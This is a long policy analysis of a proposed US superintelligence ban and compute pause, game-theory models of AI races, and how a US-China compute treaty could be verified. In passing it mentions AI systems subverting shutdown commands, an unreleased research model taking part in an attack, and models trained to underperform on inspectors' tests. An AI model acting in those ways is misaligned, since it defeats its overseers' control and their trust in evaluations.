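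The Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in." Sanders's office quoted these conditions in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill he proposed in March to stop the construction of new AI data centers. Six months later, he and Casar left both conditions out of their bill.

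There is a case for an unconditional ban. "Broad scientific consensus" works in a public appeal, but a statute would have to specify who decides that scientists agree, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would press for an early decision. An unconditional ban would leave that decision to Congress, but the law would offer no route to approval even if researchers solved the safety problem.

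Some supporters may not want the ban to last forever. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future," the Associated Press reported.

### How the pause would start and end

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. Sanders and Casar did not define "advanced" development in their September 3 summary. According to Stan, their later section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10^25 training operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that threshold in 2023.

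By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24, and the company could go ahead. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10^25, and the company would have to wait.

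A limit on training compute is easier to check than a limit on intelligence, because a company can calculate the compute before training starts. But compute is only loosely related to ability, since developers get more ability from the same amount as training methods improve, and they can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. A model built in these ways might stay below the limit and still be more capable than older models above it. The precursor ban could still apply to it, because that ban depends on what a system can do.

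The sponsors justified the pause partly by citing the industry's own promises. Sanders's office said Meta had committed to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. These commitments left each company to judge when it had reached that point, a choice the bill would remove.

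Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that banning AI advances would be "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar responded to this type of criticism when he released the bill's text, saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs."

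Both are partly right. Many specialized scientific models, including those that predict protein structures, have used far less than 10^25 operations, so work on them could continue. But scientists also use the largest general-purpose models, and the pause would stop companies from building better ones.

The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the agency opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. "Fully staffed" is also an odd test, because most agencies always have some vacancies. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by not filling its posts. A president could also rush through weak rules to end the pause sooner.

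Stan and the Associated Press do not make clear how the pause would apply to existing models. Stopping development would not by itself stop a company from selling a finished model, but it is uncertain whether a company could still use more training to correct a fault in a model already above the threshold. Blocking repairs to a dangerous model would make little sense, so the sponsors should add an exception for them.

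### What the department would do

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have cabinet rank. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice. As the sponsors describe it, the board could not block decisions.

After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would first need a charter from the department, Stan reports. It would then submit a plan before developing a model and need final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of development.

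That monitoring would matter because some accidents happen before a company seeks approval to release a model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator that checked only finished products might not have seen it. A regulator that reviewed OpenAI's plans and followed its tests could have asked whether the agents were able to reach the internet.

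If monitoring found a dangerous capability, the department would supervise its removal. Sanders and Casar give subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks as examples of such capabilities. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses may still have the capability. Users have often found ways around refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can often undo them. The September 3 definition of superintelligence reflected this difference by including systems that people could easily modify to have the forbidden abilities.

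Truly removing an ability is harder. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, which works best when few other tasks depend on the same knowledge. Hacking is difficult to remove because the knowledge needed to repair a security hole is usually enough to exploit one. A department that insisted on complete removal might force companies to make their models worse at programming too.

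The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence itself. That would mean deleting every copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can do this if all the copies are on computers it controls, but if the weights have leaked or the developer has published them, nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

### Twenty years in prison

Individuals who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors call this "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons." One federal law does carry a similar penalty, but the law that deals most directly with building a nuclear weapon is much harsher.

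The matching law is section 832 of Title 18 of the US Code. It sets a sentence of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who willfully takes part in, or knowingly gives material support to, a "foreign terrorist power's" program for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The term covers designated terrorist organizations and state sponsors of terrorism. The same section allows a life sentence for developing a radiological weapon without lawful authority.

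Under Section 2272 of Title 42, anyone who knowingly helps to develop, make or possess an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison. The bill's maximum sentence for illegally building superintelligence would be five years shorter than that minimum.

The bill could still apply to people whom the nuclear laws would not. Those laws require a person to act knowingly or willfully, whereas Schlangen points out that the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. This matters for AI because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A team might not intend to build a model that can hack, yet know from experience that its next model will probably be able to.

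Nuclear law also has a clearer object, since it defines an atomic weapon as a device whose main purpose is to be used as a weapon or to develop one. Most AI companies build their models to sell as general tools, so purpose would be of little help to a prosecutor, who would have to prove that the system had a forbidden ability. US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Defendants could argue that a test as broad as exceeding human performance in most domains is too vague.

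### The "corporate death penalty"

The maximum penalty for companies would be judicial dissolution, in which a court orders the end of the business, according to Ganglani. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty." Ganglani contrasts it with the EU AI Act, which caps fines at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. Even a very rich company could not treat dissolution as a cost of doing business, as it can a fine.

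American companies are normally incorporated under state law, very often Delaware's, and state courts usually handle forced dissolutions. Federal law can still apply to them, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and valid federal law overrides state law. One precedent is RICO, the 1970 racketeering law, which allows federal judges to order the "dissolution or reorganization" of an enterprise to prevent further violations, provided they protect the rights of innocent people.

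Federal charters would give the government a less drastic option. If the department could withdraw a company's charter, it could take away the company's right to build or sell advanced AI while letting it keep its state incorporation and its other businesses.

Sanders and Casar wrote in their summary that "entities" would be subject to dissolution, without explaining whether a violation by an AI division would put its parent company at risk. The answer would make little difference to Anthropic, which does little besides AI, but an enormous difference to Google, whose parent company also runs a search engine, a video platform and a phone operating system. If parent companies were at risk, a judge might hesitate to impose the penalty at all, which would make it a weaker threat.

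### Policy toward other countries

The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Congress can direct officials to pursue a treaty but cannot negotiate one itself. The day before the bill's release, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

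The domestic pause would not depend on other countries doing the same. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He responded that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry," Roll Call reported. That is a good argument for regulation, but it leaves open what the United States should do if a foreign company keeps going.

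Sanders came closer to answering that objection. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to sit down with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and agree on a nuclear treaty, and that the United States could do the same now with China. But the bill would have American companies stop first, whereas Reagan kept American missiles in Europe until the Soviet Union had agreed to give up its own.

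## Is AI development an arms race, and why is it hard to leave one?

An arms race usually means a contest between governments to build more or better weapons. Applied to AI, the phrase can mean competition between companies, competition between the United States and China, or the military use of AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes "multiple, overlapping races" with different incentives. Ending one could leave the others going.

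AI companies compete for customers, investors and skilled staff, and they expect a large reward for building the most powerful AI first. Many of the leading companies are American, so an act of Congress could bind them. Some of the same companies are involved in the contest between the United States and China, but no legislature can bind both countries, and their governments also care about military advantage, diplomatic leverage and influence over technical standards.

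Military use of AI is the closest to an arms race in the old sense. Armed forces want AI to steer drones, sort intelligence and pick out targets. Much of that software is far smaller than the models Casar's pause would cover, so armies could go on competing even if his bill became law. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military applications from civilian ones. Separating them would be difficult with general-purpose models, because a model that can find security holes for a bank can also find them for an army.

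Casar's phrase "End the AI Arms Race," which Common Dreams quoted from his speech, could refer to any of these contests. His bill mainly addresses the first two, using domestic law for the companies and diplomacy for China.

People who want to win the race also call it an arms race. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said in his office's *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that the United States was in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party and that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority." He was promoting a bill to keep the most capable AI chips from foreign adversaries, and took no position on a pause in that release. One of his cosponsors was Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat from Massachusetts.

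Others use the phrase to argue that stopping is impossible. The commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that "we cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to," as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Whether he is right depends on what each side expects to gain and what it thinks could go wrong.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for them. The first set of scores assumes no risk of disaster. The second assumes that if at least one developer races, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that lowers both developers' scores by 10.

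| Choices | No risk of disaster | 30% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 8 for the racer, 1 for the other | 5 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 3 each | 0 each |

With no risk, racing is always the better choice. If the rival holds, a developer gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding. If the rival races, the developer gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding. So both race and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold would not solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

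Whenever anybody races, the 30% risk lowers everyone's payoff by an average of 3 points. Racing alone now yields 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so neither developer has a reason to race if the other holds back. But mutual racing is also stable, because a developer whose rival is racing gets 0 by racing and −2 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

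If the risk is below 20%, each developer would rather race whatever the other does. At 20%, the expected loss is 2 points, so racing alone yields 6, the same as mutual restraint. Above 20%, each would rather hold back if the other does too.

At a 30% risk, holding is the better bet for a developer only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold too. The developer needs 80% confidence that the rival will hold when the risk is 25%, but only 40% when the risk is 50%. Greater risk makes restraint easier to choose, but the developer always needs some assurance about the rival.

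### How large is the risk?

The dispute over a pause therefore depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks racing is. Two people who accept every other number in the table could still disagree about whether an agreement could last if one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 30%.

They could also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In this example, mutual restraint is stable when the probability of disaster multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds 2, the extra reward for racing alone. A 10% risk is therefore enough if the loss is 30, but not if it is 10. Someone who imagines a serious but recoverable accident will reach a different answer from someone who imagines human extinction.

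Ash's argument directly challenges Casar's comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them and still retaliate if attacked. Ash argued that building superintelligence and "firing" it would be the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence would not work unless the chance of disaster was well above 50%.

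*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the 50% figure is right only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If W is the gain from winning, D the loss from disaster and p the chance of disaster, a country that builds superintelligence alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × W − p × D, compared with zero if nobody builds it. The payoff is negative once p exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if D equals W, but only 10% if D is nine times W.

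This formula does not include how much a country would suffer by losing the race, so a worse loss cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does increase the trust each side needs. If the developer left behind in the worked example scored −7 instead of 1, before accounting for the risk of disaster, each developer would need to be about 91% sure that the other would cooperate, up from 67%. So Ash's fear of being left helpless is a good reason to demand better assurance.

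Nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened, so estimates of AI risk are judgments, and governments might not share them. The LessWrong post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% for a catastrophe, citing a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of one.

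### What makes a race more dangerous

Economists and philosophers were modeling AI races long before ChatGPT. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe if the team took full precautions, and disaster is certain if it took none.

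The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the three researchers call enmity. A team with zero enmity is happy for anyone to succeed, while a team with maximum enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 50% chance of disaster when two teams have maximum enmity, neither knows its own or the other's skill, and abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero because winning is no longer worth any extra danger. The race is also safer when skill matters more than cutting corners.

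If the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to take risks. But secrecy may not always be safer, since Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can also get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements.

Their model also leaves out the choice Casar wants, which is to stop. The teams decide how careful to be, but one of them always builds the AI. The model can therefore show why competition erodes safety, but not whether the competitors could agree to stop.

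A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the finding about the number of competitors. In its model, companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and as more companies join, a larger share of the industry's total resources goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

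This could help explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also creates a problem for Casar's allies. Limiting the number of companies might make the race safer, but the Pro-Human AI Declaration warns against concentrating power.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common speed limit on AI development could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to making AI more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

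Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs to his model, not forecasts. He then adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in the model chose to race that fast. His breakdown of why they race is more useful. Averaging two methods of calculation, he attributes 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

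Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are somewhat more hopeful about a company that can convincingly commit to caution, since competitors should respond by slowing down too. But the commitment would have to be hard to reverse, and few voluntary promises are.

Unlike a promise, a law can penalize racing enough that developers no longer need to trust each other to hold. Suppose a government in the two-developer example takes more than 2 points from anyone who races. Even with no risk of disaster, racing alone then yields less than 6, and racing against a racer yields less than the 1 from holding. Each developer then does better by holding, whatever the other does. The prison terms and threat of dissolution in Casar's bill could have that effect on American companies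 if they expected the government to catch them, but nobody can impose the same penalty on both Washington and Beijing.

### Would fear of disaster be enough?

Without such an authority, the racers would stop only if it were in their own interest. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, even an enormous risk will not make them stop, because a catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike. The risk therefore counts equally against racing and waiting, and does not affect the choice between them.

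The same is true in the two-developer example. If a rival is already racing, racing is 2 points better than holding, whether the risk is 10%, 30% or 90%. Tan concludes that "warning shots," disasters that fall short of destroying humanity, would not slow the race either. If he is right, incidents like the one at OpenAI might persuade voters and legislators, but they would not lead competitors to stop voluntarily.

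His conclusion depends on two strong assumptions: that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, and that a competitor cannot make disaster less likely by staying out. The second is doubtful if each racer is a separate source of danger. If each developer in the example adds an independent 30% risk by racing, the risk when both race is 51%. Racing against a rival who also races then yields −2.1, slightly worse than the −2 from holding, so each developer should hold even if it expects the other to race.

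The strength of Tan's argument depends on where the danger comes from. If the first superintelligence determines everyone's fate, a second developer joining the race may add little risk, and the argument is strong. But if any developer can release a system that causes a catastrophe, every developer that stops makes the world safer.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a country that pauses can still win the race safely. They describe four situations. In the first, each country pauses whatever the other does. In the second, both race. In the third, each pauses if it trusts the other. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up.

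Their formula shows how much harder it is to pause alone. One example assumes two equally capable countries, a winner that takes everything, a 15% risk from racing and little uncertainty about what building superintelligence would require. A mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a country to pause while its rival races, losing control has to be nearly nine times as bad. Between those figures, either a mutual pause or a race could last, and diplomacy could determine which one happens.

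But in this model, two countries that pause still compete for superintelligence, only more carefully, and one of them eventually gets it. That is closer to a temporary pause for safety than to the permanent ban in Casar's bill. Two of the researchers, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition. The researchers also argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously, but one of their main American examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

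The leaders of two AI companies have said they would prefer the better outcome of a stag hunt, the one where everyone cooperates. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and then ask what would have to change.

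In their account, whether companies stop racing depends on trust and transparency. If each company thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster. With more trust, they could either stop or keep racing, and with enough trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Learning sooner what the other is doing usually helps, but it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

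A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger begins when AI gets ahead of it. At low risk, the companies race. At intermediate risk, they may race or keep AI in step with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

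Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival sees the result and responds. OpenAI's unreleased research model shows that this is a practical problem. The two economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay before rivals find out. This is consistent with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous, because that finding concerns teams that have no agreement and learn how close the race is. The evaluators would instead help companies learn whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

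### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. As Fudenberg and Koh describe the proposal, the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

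In the two-developer example, such a threat makes racing alone less rewarding. Suppose a rival could stop a lone racer half the time, leaving the racer with 3 instead of 8. Racing alone would then yield 5.5 on average, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, even with no risk of an AI disaster. The threat would work only if the rival could detect the project in time and the racer believed the rival would act.

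It could also go badly wrong, because an attack on a data center might start a war, and a government might mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a simple game. Both countries end up sabotaging each other instead of being deterred by the threat of sabotage, although cooperation would bring more economic growth. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the game includes risks such as misuse and loss of control.

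### Is there really a race?

All these models assume that competitors want to reach powerful AI first. Some critics think that description is misleading, or even that it helps create the race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that both an actual race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. If each government hears that the other will never stop, it has less reason to hold back.

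Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a government that speeds up because it expects competition may be causing some of that competition. The two-developer example leaves this out because it treats the other side's choice as fixed.

Companies can also profit from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms promoting a contest with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." An argument that helps the industry avoid regulation could still be true, but legislators should ask for evidence rather than take the industry's word for it.

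Critics also question whether the two countries are competing for the same thing. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a Substack essay, argues that China is racing to spread AI through its economy, not to build AGI, citing a Chinese plan for 70% adoption by 2027. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues more generally that reducing the geopolitics of AI to a race for supremacy obscures the political and economic conditions that shape the technology.

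Calling AI development a race also suggests that there is a finish line, and there may not be one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) instead compares the competition to an event with several disciplines, and argues for putting resilience and risk management at the center of national strategy. If countries can do well without being first, they have less reason to take risks. In the risk-free version of the example, if the score for being left behind rose from 1 to 4, a developer whose rival was already racing would do better by holding than by racing.

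A good reply to the claim about China is that a country can adopt AI widely while its companies pursue superintelligence. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that opponents of a one-sided moratorium cite this plan as an example. The plan is enough to worry American officials, though it does not show that the Chinese government has the same goal.

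A race can also begin by mistake. If each side wrongly believes the other is racing, both may speed up, making the belief true. Calling the race a myth would not be enough to stop it, because each government would still need evidence of what the other is doing.

If the critics are right that China is not trying to build superintelligence, though, Casar's case becomes stronger, because the main objection to an American pause, that China would carry on and win, loses much of its force. American companies would still be competing with each other, and Congress could act on that without determining what China's government wants.

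## Could the United States and China agree to stop, and check that the other had?

President Kennedy's "small planet" line comes from a speech he gave at American University in Washington on June 10, 1963. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he asked Americans to reconsider their attitude toward the Soviet Union. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not do so either.

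The talks opened on July 15. The negotiators had a text ten days later, and the three foreign ministers signed it on August 5. These talks are about the best precedent for Casar's hope that a rival might rather negotiate than race. But the treaty contained only part of what Kennedy wanted.

### Why the test ban left out underground tests

Kennedy had hoped to ban all nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits them in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests if no radioactive debris leaves the country.

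The gap exists because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Each could detect an explosion in the open air without the other's help, for example by sampling the air for fallout. With the instruments of the time, a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies. He had offered two or three visits but then withdrew the offer.

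So the treaty covered only tests that could be verified. It greatly reduced fallout, but the United States conducted more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb in 1964.

A later treaty is more like current AI proposals because it set a threshold. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure an explosion from a distance. In 1988 each let the other's scientists take measurements at its test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules for on-site measurement.

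Kennedy moved first on atmospheric tests, but his promise was conditional. He had reason to set a condition, because an earlier moratorium based on voluntary promises had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing after almost three years. The pause in Casar's bill has no such condition, so an American president could not lift it just because a Chinese company had kept going.

### What inspectors could count

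Arms control works best with objects that are big, rare and hard to move. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI fits badly into traditional arms control because its main effects may come from changing other systems. Technologies are also hard to restrain when their military and civilian uses look alike. A finished model is a set of files, so nobody can count its copies by satellite.

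Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialized chips. They are expensive, they use a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make them. Most verification proposals therefore start with chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reviews eight such proposals. It divides the work into three jobs: monitoring the chips inspectors know about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

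The first job is the easiest to do well. Inspectors could work inside the data centers, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. Companies would report their large training runs, and inspectors could rerun part of a declared run to see whether it gave the same result. They could also compare the declared work with how much the chips could have done in that time. A company that accounted for only half of its computing would have to explain the rest. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power, and inspectors could check that it stayed off.

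Tracking new chips is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chip factories need. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too big and complicated to hide.

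Hidden chips are the weak point in verification. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

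Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal which buildings they are in. Epoch had located data centers that held only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites and relied on public information. Governments should be able to locate a much larger share using intelligence agencies, tax records and mandatory declarations.

Satellites can help, mainly because data centers need conspicuous cooling equipment. They reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit of AI computing power. Smaller sites might escape detection because they look much like other commercial buildings and have fewer employees who might report them.

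The United States and China could probably check each other's largest data centers fairly well without permission, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could detect the atmospheric nuclear tests they banned in 1963. Checking smaller data centers would require inspections like those Khrushchev refused for underground tests.

### A treaty on paper

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty based on these methods in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. It is this strict because the institute fears human extinction.

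The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would handle the restrictions and inspections. The United States and China could each also verify compliance by their own means, so neither would have to trust an international agency completely.

The central rule sets two limits on training compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
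|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

The upper limit is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the pause in Casar's bill would apply. It would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, since the draft restricts training far more than use.

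To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips and move them into monitored facilities. Anyone could keep chips elsewhere, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24 operations, but 18 days to reach the lower one of 10^22. This assumes each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. The chip limit would therefore enforce the upper threshold fairly well, but inspectors would need other ways to catch people who crossed the lower one without approval.

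Scher and colleagues also want to prohibit some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to verify, since an algorithm, unlike a chip, might be just an idea in somebody's head. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. Such a ban might be easier to impose in a country whose government already watches its scientists closely, but foreign inspectors might find it harder to get honest answers there.

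Countries that refused to join could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the members would disrupt a project to build superintelligence, possibly through sabotage, which might start a war.

The four researchers acknowledge that the plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, might expose sensitive information to inspectors, and carries some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, which makes sense given the history of nuclear testing. The two countries could try out inspection methods at a few data centers before either accepted a limit.

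### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A training run of 10^25 operations produces a more capable model each year as methods and data improve, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year.

Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations today. The table shows how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model later, and how long that would take on 10,000 H100s, roughly the largest cluster that satellites might miss. The training times assume the same chip speed as before.

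| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time on 10,000 H100s | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |

At this rate, in about 15 months developers could use fewer than 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 to train today, and the pause in Casar's bill would no longer cover the training run. After about two years and seven months, they would need fewer than 10^24, and even the strict draft treaty would allow the run with approval.

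Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed those models, and governments relying on outside estimates might have thought it covered them.

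Diplomats could respond by lowering the limit every year. But each reduction would bring more companies, universities and eventually hobbyists under the rules, and require inspectors to find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones remain much more effective.

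These calculations may be too pessimistic about a world with a treaty. The sixfold yearly gain in efficiency is an estimate, and if efficiency only tripled each year, the computing needed to train a 10^26 model would take about 25 months to fall below 10^25. More importantly, progress in algorithms depends partly on experiments that need many chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If an agreement limited the total computing used for AI research, and not only the size of each training run, algorithms would probably improve more slowly.

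A treaty could also limit what models can do. That would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to test the models, and a developer could hide a model or train it to do badly on the tests. Compute limits would still help inspectors decide where to look first. A compute treaty signed in 2026 would give the two governments time, and they would need a plan for using it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

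The two governments have not come close to negotiating such an agreement. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents, and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

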